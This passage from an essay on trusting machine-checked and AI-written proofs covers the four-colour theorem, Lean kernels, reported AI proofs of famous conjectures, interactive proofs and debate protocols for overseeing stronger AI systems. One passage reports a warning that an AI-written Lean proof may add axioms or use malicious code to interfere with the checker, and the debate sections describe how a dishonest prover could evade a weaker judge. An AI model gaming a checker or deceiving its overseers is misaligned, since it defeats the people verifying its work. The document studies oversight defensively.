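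3. Make a finite list of clusters such that any map of the kind in step 1 must contain at least one of them.
4. Show that every cluster on the list is reducible. The map in step 1 would then have to contain something it cannot contain, so there is no such map.

The simplest reducible cluster is a single country with three neighbours. If a neighbour absorbs it and the smaller map can be coloured with four colours, then so can the original map, because the country's neighbours use at most three colours and leave at least one for it.

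Kempe also knew that every map has a country with five neighbours or fewer. If exactly three countries meet at every corner, and the sea counts as a country, then subtracting each country's number of neighbours from 6 and adding up the results always gives 12. For example, the six faces of a cube each have four neighbours, and 6 × (6 − 4) = 12. The total can be above zero only if some country has fewer than six neighbours. Kempe's list therefore needed only single countries. His argument worked for those with up to four neighbours but failed for those with five, which Appel and Haken had to replace with larger clusters of countries.

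Their list had between 1,800 and 2,000 clusters, depending on the version of the proof, and they later cut it to fewer than 1,500. They showed by hand that the list was complete, in hundreds of pages of text and diagrams, but they needed about 1,200 hours of computer time to show that the clusters were reducible. Some clusters have a ring of fourteen countries around them. Such a ring can be coloured with four colours in 199,291 ways, not counting those that only swap one colour for another, and a checker has to consider how each colouring affects the cluster inside. At a minute each, that would take about 3,300 hours, or nearly two working years, for one cluster. A person who made one mistake per thousand colourings would make about 200 mistakes.

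### Simon says

The American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians who accepted the four-colour theorem had changed what they meant by a proof. Until then, he said, a proof had been surveyable, meaning that a person could follow it from beginning to end. Nobody can survey the part the computer did. People believe that part because they have evidence that the machine and the program work properly, much as a physicist trusts a reading from a sound instrument. Tymoczko concluded that the proof includes a kind of experiment, whereas philosophers had usually held that mathematicians know theorems *a priori*, without relying on observation.

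He illustrated this with a story about Mars, where a mathematical genius called Simon proves many new results in the ordinary way. Later he starts to write that a proof is too long to include but that he has verified it. At first he does this only for tedious lemmas, then for more abstract ones and finally for whole theorems. Other Martians can reconstruct only some of the proofs. Simon's prestige is so great that they accept all his results, and "Simon says" becomes a recognised justification in Martian mathematics.

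Tymoczko thought that "by computer" played the same role in the proof of the four-colour theorem, since at that point the reader stops following the proof and takes something on authority. He granted that people have good grounds for trusting computers, whereas the Martians have only Simon's reputation. The story therefore fits a superior mind better than it fits Appel and Haken's computer. Simon does have a track record of sorts, since the Martians managed to reconstruct some of his results, but presumably only his easier theorems.

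Paul Teller, in *Computer Proof* (1980), replied that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. An argument that nobody can survey may still be a proof. People want surveyable proofs because they have trouble telling whether other proofs are correct. In his view, computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs but didn't change what a proof is. This seems right about the word "proof", but the Martians still can't tell whether Simon has one.

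Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980) that calculation had always had an empirical side. The young Carl Friedrich Gauss is supposed to have added the numbers from 1 to 100 by making fifty pairs that each come to 101. Anyone who accepts his total of 5,050 assumes that the method is sound, that he applied it properly, that he multiplied correctly and that he wrote down the figure he got. Trusting a computer requires the same assumptions. Their argument is persuasive, and Locke had already allowed that Newton could know a theorem by remembering that he once proved it. But a reader can redo Gauss's sum in a minute, while checking Appel and Haken's proof took a large computer and, preferably, a program written by somebody else.

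Tyler Burge argues in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that what people learn from a computer need not be empirical knowledge, even though they have to look at the screen to learn it. Looking, he says, only gives them access to the message. He holds that people are entitled to accept what a source presents as true if they understand it and have no stronger reasons to reject it. He extends this to computers because a machine that produces intelligible statements either is a rational source or depends on one. The entitlement lapses when people have reasons for doubt, as the engineers do, since they found nothing wrong with the bridge themselves and do not know what the superior mind wants.

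### How a computer checks a proof

Appel and Haken's program did the calculations, but nobody had proved that the program was correct. Formal verification goes further by putting the whole argument in a form that a computer can check line by line. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

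A formal proof that 2 + 2 = 4 shows how small the steps are. Write S(*n*) for the number after *n*, so that 1 is S(0), 2 is S(1), 3 is S(2) and 4 is S(3). Addition has two rules: *a* + 0 = *a*, and *a* + S(*b*) = S(*a* + *b*). Then:

1. 2 + 2 is 2 + S(1), by the definition of 2.
2. 2 + S(1) is S(2 + 1), by the second rule.
3. 2 + 1 is 2 + S(0), which is S(2 + 0), by the definition of 1 and the second rule.
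4. 2 + 0 is 2, by the first rule.
5. So 2 + 2 is S(S(2)), which is S(3), which is 4, by the definitions of 3 and 4.

To confirm each line, a checker only has to compare symbols with the rules, as Turing's clerk would.

Nobody could write out every tiny inference in a serious proof. In Lean, the system most popular with mathematicians, the writer states the theorem in a formal language and proves it using shortcuts. A large program expands the shortcuts into the full chain of inferences, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks each one against the rules. If the large program makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the faulty proof, so people need to trust only the kernel. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor who doesn't need to know the business, only whether the accounts balance.

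Writers can also build on what others have proved. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, according to Hales.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem with a similar system called Coq. He proved inside the system that his program for checking the clusters was correct, and then ran it. Readers now had to trust only Coq's general-purpose kernel, which many other people had used and examined, instead of a program written specially for this proof.

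A formal check also verifies each step regardless of the prover's motives, so Simon could have settled the Martians' doubts by submitting formal proofs.

### What people still have to trust

Kernels can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, mentions a recent soundness bug in Lean, which could have let a false proof through. The usual remedy is to run several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written kernels in different languages, and that these are unlikely to share a bug. But several kernels, like several experts who agree, are better than one only to the extent that their faults are independent. A flaw in the logic they all implement would affect every one of them.

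In a post copied on hackers.pub, the mathematician Terence Tao warns that an AI-written Lean proof may add axioms to the three standard ones, or use malicious code to interfere with the checking. Added axioms are fairly easy to detect, because other programs can list the axioms a theorem uses.

It is harder to be sure that the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 = 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The answer has to be another natural number, so Lean's designers chose 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. Suppose somebody offers the engineers a formal proof that their bridge is safe. The formal statement is that the bridge's strength minus its load, in whole tonnes, is never less than zero. If the bridge can carry 200 tonnes and has 300 on it, Lean calculates 200 − 300 as 0, which is not less than zero. The statement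 is therefore true of every bridge, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof even for a bridge that would collapse under its load.

Buzzard gives an example of the opposite mistake, in which the formal statement is false. He writes what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more, but he lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, but a sound kernel will reject any attempted proof. People therefore tend to discover this kind of mistake when the proof fails, but they can miss one that makes a statement too easy to prove, as with the bridge.

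A Lean expert would spot either mistake in a two-line statement, but some statements are far longer. Buzzard describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a branch of algebra. That statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. If a wrong definition left a real group off the list, the statement would be false, so a proof is evidence against that kind of mistake. It is weaker evidence against a definition that lets in too much.

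### Twelve referees and some oranges

In 1611 Johannes Kepler guessed that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space (exactly π/√18). Thomas Hales, an American mathematician, announced a proof in 1998 with his student Samuel Ferguson. It reduced the infinitely many possible packings to a finite but enormous calculation. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of argument and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

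The journal *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees to check Hales's proof. After four years, Xataka reports, they declared themselves "99 per cent" sure that it was correct. They had found no serious error, but they could not certify all the computer calculations, and the editor told Hales that they had run out of energy and would never be able to. The journal published the proof anyway in 2005. The 99 per cent is hard to interpret. Nobody had counted how often referees in that position turn out to be wrong, so the figure reflected only how sure these referees felt.

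Hales had by then decided that a computer should check the whole proof. He announced a project called Flyspeck in January 2003 and finished it in August 2014, after about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of formal proof. His colleagues found and corrected mistakes in the original proof, but none of them invalidated it. Sceptics no longer had to wonder whether the twelve referees had missed an error in the calculations. The remaining doubts concerned the kernels and the formal statement, which was short enough for a person to read.

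Even very good mathematicians have wanted this kind of reassurance. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, asked people to check by computer a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he was not entirely sure of it. Johan Commelin led the check, which succeeded. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he had feared that he would spend two years on it and then hear that everyone already knew the theorem was true because Scholze had proved it. Scholze's colleagues seem to have been about as ready to accept his word as the Martians were to accept Simon's, even though Scholze himself had doubts.

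### Proofs that AI systems write

For years, translating a proof into a formal language took far more work than reading it. In 2026 AI systems began to do the translation. Hales reports that in March the company Math Inc. produced a formal proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions, first in 500,000 lines and then in 200,000. In September Anthropic announced that its system had taken 11 days to write a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s.

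Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the result. His own computer ran out of memory during the check, and he told the company that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. It is slightly awkward for a checker to depend on the prover's computer, though anyone else with a big enough machine can repeat the check.

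AI systems were also starting to find proofs that people had not found. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed that an internal system had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can ever break down. OpenAI claims that it can, in a finite time, and published an ordinary paper along with a Lean proof. The company says the system took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and check it, figures that Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* repeats.

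Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the result as a genuine but controversial solution. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. If so, nobody has read the argument that Lean's kernel checked. The conclusion still looks safe, but the Lean proof does not guarantee that any particular line in the paper is correct.

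### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, having posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report the company's claim that it had fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. They put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent. Buzzard says that about 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code, which need not be a complete proof.

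According to his post, of about 290 theorems that came with code, some 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covers the conjecture, but a reader who sees the paper and the code side by side could easily assume it does.

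Mint, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three preprints the next day, because a sign error had ruined the argument in one and affected two related papers, and that it revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues note that such repairs are normal in research mathematics. None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof, but this is very weak evidence that Lean prevents errors. More than half of the papers had no Lean code, so a single error in a random paper would have had a better than even chance of being in one of those.

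OpenAI itself warned that the unformalised results might have problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The company had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group did not endorse the findings. In mid-November Buzzard wrote that people had not answered all the basic questions about many of the papers with Lean code, though he had no reason to think that any of those papers would fail.

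OpenAI's next big claim was about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind most of particle physics. On 26 October it said that a model had proved that the theory exists, meaning that it has a rigorous mathematical foundation. That is half of another of the million-dollar problems. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private and asked five outside physicists to assess it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November they said they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the long written proof. They did roughly what the engineers might do with a formal proof about the bridge, checking that it answered the right question and relying on the kernel to verify the steps.

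### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly one half, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no ordinary paper.

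The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) came out the next day and certified the proof as correct. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. It is a few lines long and explicitly excludes the number 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but must be given one in Lean. Dozens of people independently compiled the code and got the same file. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the file was Mathlib's statement and not something that merely looked like it. Several kernels accepted the proof, including two that have been proved unable to accept a false one, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent.

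Individual mathematicians repeated the checks. Sutherland recorded that one independently written kernel checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo, found no errors, and published his scripts so that others could repeat them (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). These checks overlap considerably because they all depend on Lean's logic and Mathlib's definitions. Even so, an unusual number of people and programs would have to miss a fault for it to stay hidden.

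For the engineers, the most useful feature of the case may be that people other than the prover wrote the statement beforehand, without knowing who would try to prove it or how. Simon would find it much harder to cheat if the Martians set the questions.

The next table gives the approximate length of several formal proofs and how long a person would need to read each one at one line a minute for 1,750 hours a year.

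| Formal proof | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture (2014) | 500,000 | 5 years |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions, shortened | 200,000 | 2 years |
| Yang–Mills existence | 1 million | 10 years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 124 years |
| Riemann hypothesis, as announced | 17 million | 162 years |
| Riemann hypothesis, five days later | 76,000 | 9 months |

The last row shows why we shouldn't judge a truth by the length of its first proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein checked that version too. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge had let the original run long partly as a joke and expected most of it to be unnecessary. But a shorter proof isn't always easier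 to follow. The edition Sernau's team made for people to read is about four times as long as the compact one.

### Correct, but not yet understood

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted he was "presenting the world with a complete argument before having mastered" the mathematics around it. Nobody else had mastered it either. Rubinstein has been writing a guide with the help of several AI systems, and it had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The guide derives the hypothesis from thirteen other statements in classical terms, but doesn't yet prove any of them outright.

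*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, argues that work like this does not count as a proof. They think a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and should give them insight. This revives Tymoczko's requirement that a proof be surveyable, and Teller's reply still applies. Whether the hypothesis is true and whether anyone understands why are separate questions, and the first now has about as firm an answer as mathematics can give. De Toffoli and Duede themselves point out that human proofs are often full of gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. News of a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI, came out on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. People can read his manuscript of some 900 pages, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reports that Masullo himself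 says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. Someone who only wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true would do better to rely on Alpöge's proof, even though nobody could read it.

Mathematicians usually want more than that. They had hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would contain ideas they could use elsewhere, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that the length and rough state of Alpöge's proof made it impossible to tell whether it did. Such proofs are hard to learn from, and Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* suggests a reason. Human authors have usually spent months on approaches that failed, so they know which steps are important and which are routine, and their writing reflects this. A kernel checks every line in the same way, and a reader who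 has only the lines can't tell which ones are important.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI but worry about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They think that doing this badly would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. Risking wrong definitions for the sake of speed seems to me a mistake, because later proofs would be built on them.

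There are signs that people can catch up. One of OpenAI's October papers proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and Superinteressante reports that within a few weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed its argument to half a page. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped to formulate the official problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, people could have done what the model did with more time and more colleagues, so the model's advantage was one of degree. Nobody can yet say that confidently of the Riemann proof.

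A proof the engineers could check but not understand would be useful to them. If they had written the formal statement themselves and its premises described the real bridge, a proof checker might confirm overnight that the bridge was going to fail, and they could close it in the morning. But they still wouldn't know which part to strengthen, or whether another bridge of the same design was in danger.

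## How a weak checker can test a far stronger prover

Lean's kernel checks every line of a proof, which somebody must first write out in full. In 1985, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and *Trading Group Theory for Randomness*, by László Babai, showed that a checker can sometimes test a claim without a full written proof. In both papers, a weak verifier questions a far more powerful prover and chooses some of the questions at random. The prover may be lying, but it can't know the random questions in advance, even if it knows everything else.

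### Finding a route and checking one

Some claims are easy to check without questioning the prover. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long on a mathematical map. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* points out that anyone with the same data could check the route, but nobody knew whether a shorter one existed. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units. In May 2004, they proved that Helsgaun's route was the shortest possible, after a computation that would have taken one computer about 85 years.

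A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if some method always solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that can be checked that quickly. "Is there a round trip of at most 855,597 units?" is in NP because the route is the certificate. Nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that can always prove that no shorter trip exists.

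The engineers at the bridge may face the same imbalance. A superior mind that says the bridge will fail may be able to point to one overloaded joint. If it says the bridge is safe, it is making a claim about every joint under every load, which is more like saying that no shorter route exists.

Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same. If they were, and the algorithms for solving NP problems were fast in practice, a machine could find a proof of reasonable length almost as easily as it could check one. Finding proofs, the skill Locke called sagacity, would then be routine. Most experts think the classes differ.

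AI systems have recently produced results close to this question. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI claimed on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had found a much faster method for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a long list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all be satisfied at once. The method would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which hundreds of papers assume, but it is still too slow to put 3-SAT in P. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that on 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. These proofs don't settle whether P equals NP either, though the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

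A superior mind may not need to solve the hardest cases of such problems. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that if an AI system seems to solve them, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in the real world. Such a mind could be right about almost every real bridge without having a general method to show anyone.

### Proving a difference that the checker cannot see

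In an interactive proof, an honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover, however powerful, may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

One of the earliest examples, which Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson published in 1986, is about graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if one can relabel the points of the first so that it becomes the second. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines meeting at every point, but they are not isomorphic, because one can follow the lines from any point to any other in the hexagon but not in the triangles. In graphs with a thousand points, such a difference may be very hard to find. A relabelling is a certificate that two graphs *are* isomorphic, but nobody knows how to give a short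 certificate for every pair that is not.

Suppose the prover claims that graphs A and B are not isomorphic. Then:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. The verifier relabels the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. They repeat this 20 times, and the verifier rejects the claim at the first wrong answer.

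If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover able to tell them apart will be right every time. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of A looks exactly like a shuffled copy of B, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. It will be right in each round with probability 1/2, and in all 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

Joy Milne's test with the T-shirts worked in much the same way. Both tests depend on secrecy. If a prover could read the result of the coin toss in the verifier's memory, it would pass every round whether or not the graphs differed.

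By the end, the verifier is almost certain that the graphs differ but doesn't know how. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff saw that this could be useful, and defined a zero-knowledge proof as one from which the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems, so that an overseer can check a claim while the evidence for it stays confidential.

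### Checking a total without adding it up

The graph test works for only one kind of claim, but the sum-check protocol works for a great many. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed it around 1990. The prover claims a total for a formula's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1, and the verifier checks that total without doing the addition.

Take the formula *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *xy*, and work modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The formula gives 0, 0, 2 and 3 for the four settings of *x* and *y*, so the true total is 5. The verifier can work out *g* for any one pair of numbers. Then:

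1. The prover leaves *x* as an unknown, X, adds up over *y* only, and sends the result, 5X.
2. The verifier tries X = 0 and X = 1. The results are 0 and 5, which add up to the claimed total.
3. The verifier draws a random number from 0 to 100 and gets 7. Since 5 × 7 is 35, the prover must now show that *g*(7, 0) + *g*(7, 1) = 35.
4. The prover sends *g*(7, Y), which is 14 + 7Y.
5. The verifier tries Y = 0 and Y = 1. The results are 14 and 21, which add up to 35.
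6. The verifier draws again and gets 10. The prover's formula gives 14 + 70 = 84. The verifier works out *g*(7, 10) from the original formula, also gets 84, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims a total of 6. It cannot send 5X, because the verifier would notice that 0 and 5 don't add up to 6, so it sends something like 6X. But 6X and 5X agree only when X is 0. Once the verifier draws 7, the prover is committed to 42, but the true value is 35. To justify 42, it needs another false formula, perhaps 14 + 14Y, which agrees with the true one only when Y is 0. When the verifier draws 10, the false formula gives 154, which is 53 modulo 101. The verifier calculates the value itself, gets 84, and rejects the claim.

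Because 101 is prime, two different formulas of this simple kind agree for at most one of the 101 numbers. The liar goes undetected only if one of the two draws lands on such a number, which has a probability of at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent. The verifier can make this probability as small as it likes by choosing a larger prime.

Adding up the four numbers directly would have been quicker, but each new variable doubles the number of terms and adds only one round of questions. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ terms, and a computer that added a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. The verifier would ask 100 questions and work out the formula once. In each round the prover must answer before it knows which number the verifier will draw, and a false answer nearly always forces it to give another false answer in the next round. The verifier can check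 the last answer unaided, so it catches any lie that has continued to the final round.

### What a checker could learn about perfect play

Logic can be turned into arithmetic of this kind. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. A list of conditions becomes a formula that equals 1 for every setting that satisfies them all and 0 for every other, so its total is the number of solutions. A prover that shows the total is 0 has shown that there is no solution, which is the kind of "no" for which nobody knows a short certificate. The prime must be larger than the number of settings, or a large total could leave a remainder of 0.

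Around 1990, Adi Shamir proved in *IP = PSPACE* that the problems with interactive proofs (IP) are exactly those a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time (PSPACE). The memory can grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question.

Many board games with a fixed limit on the number of moves fall in this class. White can force a win if White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another move, and so on until White wins. A computer could check this by trying one line of play after another and reusing the same memory, but if each player makes 40 moves and has 30 choices every time, there are about 10¹¹⁸ lines. The protocol turns "whatever Black replies" into a product and "White has a move" into a slightly longer expression that equals 1 if any of the moves works. Extra rounds keep the powers in the formula from growing too large.

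A superior mind could therefore convince a mediocre player that White wins with perfect play. Beating that player a thousand times would not show this, because a better defender might not have lost. Shamir's theorem holds even if the prover is dishonest and has unlimited power, as long as the rules are exact and the prover cannot predict the verifier's random numbers.

An honest prover in the theorem may have to know totals over all 10¹¹⁸ lines, which no physical machine could compute by going through the lines. A mind that saw that White was winning would still fail the test unless it could also produce the totals. Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum made the method more practical in *Delegating Computation* (2008). For many ordinary computations, their honest prover does only moderately more work than the computation takes, and the verifier does far less.

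### Reading a few letters of a long proof

Reading random lines is a poor way to check an ordinary proof. If one of the 17 million lines in the original Riemann proof had been wrong, someone who read a thousand lines at random would have had about a 0.006 per cent chance of finding it.

In the early 1990s computer scientists found a format, called a probabilistically checkable proof, that lets a verifier test a proof by checking whether the symbols in a few randomly chosen places fit together. One can rewrite any formal proof in this format, which makes it longer but spreads mistakes throughout the text if the claim is false. Johan Håstad later showed that reading three bits, each a 0 or a 1, is enough to catch a false claim almost half the time. Twenty such checks read only 60 bits and would miss a false claim about once in a million.

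The verifier still has to read the statement, and the proof must not change once the checking starts. If the prover could choose each bit after learning which one the verifier had asked for, it could choose bits that pass the check.

### Two debaters and a judge

The question about the bridge may depend partly on whether a competent engineer would call a certain crack serious, and nobody can write that judgement as a formula. Computer scientists treat such a judgement as an oracle, a box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can see. The sum-check protocol fails here because the verifier may draw values that mean nothing to an engineer. Suppose *x* is 1 if a joint has a brace and 0 if it does not. An engineer can judge the joint in either case, but not if the verifier draws *x* = 7.

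A result *relativises* if it still holds no matter which oracle everyone can consult, and Shamir's result does not. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites the view of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei found a way round this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) by adding a second prover. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. If one says that a bridge will fail because a certain joint is overloaded, the other has to say which part it disputes, perhaps the weight of the traffic. They keep narrowing the dispute until they reach a claim the judge can settle directly. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones and the debate goes six levels deep, the judge looks at only one of the argument's million final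 claims.

They showed that a judge limited to quick computations can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE this way. For example, to debate whether White can force a win in the board game, the debaters play it and the judge sees who wins. If both play perfectly, the result shows whether White can force a win. The argument relativises because the judge never needs to extend the question to numbers like 7.

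Debate takes the verifier much less work than Shamir's protocol but needs much stronger assumptions. If White's player is far better than Black's, White may win from a losing position, and the judge will draw the wrong conclusion. According to Chen and colleagues, the two systems must be equally capable and have the right incentives, and one of them must be truthful. Irving and his co-authors acknowledged that this last condition depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge must also be right about the final claim. A second superior mind would help the engineers only if it were about as good as the first and had some reason to oppose the first when the first was wrong.

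### Mistakes that nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described what she called the obfuscated arguments problem, which researchers had encountered in trials with human debaters. A dishonest debater can sometimes give an argument that must contain a mistake, even though neither debater can find it.

For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime without revealing its factors, and no publicly known method could find them in a reasonable time on today's computers. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. He divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and says of each that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that exactly one of these ten statements is false, but she has to guess which one to dispute. If she guesses wrong, her opponent is telling the truth about that range and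 wins. If she guesses right, he divides that range into ten again. The chance that she guesses right three times in a row is one in a thousand.

The judge cannot take her word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. In this example the judge could run the quick test himself, but there may be no such test for the bridge.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras dealt with part of the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024). They assume that a computation of manageable length, with human judgement at some steps, can reach the right answer. One debater writes out the steps. The other does the same computation, compares the two versions and objects to the first wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. Both debaters can finish in a reasonable time, however long the computation would take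 the judge. The result applies only to questions for which an honest AI system could write out such a computation.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reproduces a version for uncertain answers, since people do not always give the same judgement. At each step the first debater states the probability of a "yes". If the second debater objects, the judge estimates that probability by asking for the judgement many times. The theorem assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz, which means that changing the probability of every human answer by at most one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by at most K points. Even when K is 1, the formula gives about 20 million samples. That number doesn't grow with the length of the computation, and such proofs seldom aim for small numbers, but it is far too many times to ask a committee of engineers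 the same question.

The same three researchers went further in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* cites it as the work that addresses obfuscation. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then has to say which estimate is wrong and whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

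The estimator can doubt an argument's conclusion without finding the mistake. Suppose one of a hundred steps is false, but nobody can tell which. The estimator can give each step a probability of 99 per cent, and these small doubts add up, as they did in Locke's long chains, so the conclusion remains doubtful. If the prover can't find the mistake either, it has no good way to show that any particular estimate is wrong. But a prover with a sound argument can defend the steps that the estimator has rated too low.

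The theorem here assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates do not change the conclusion, and that the debaters have comparable computing power. These conditions exclude some sound arguments. An honest prover may be unable to win with a true claim if its only proof depends on a hundred delicate, essential steps.

### One prover that forgets

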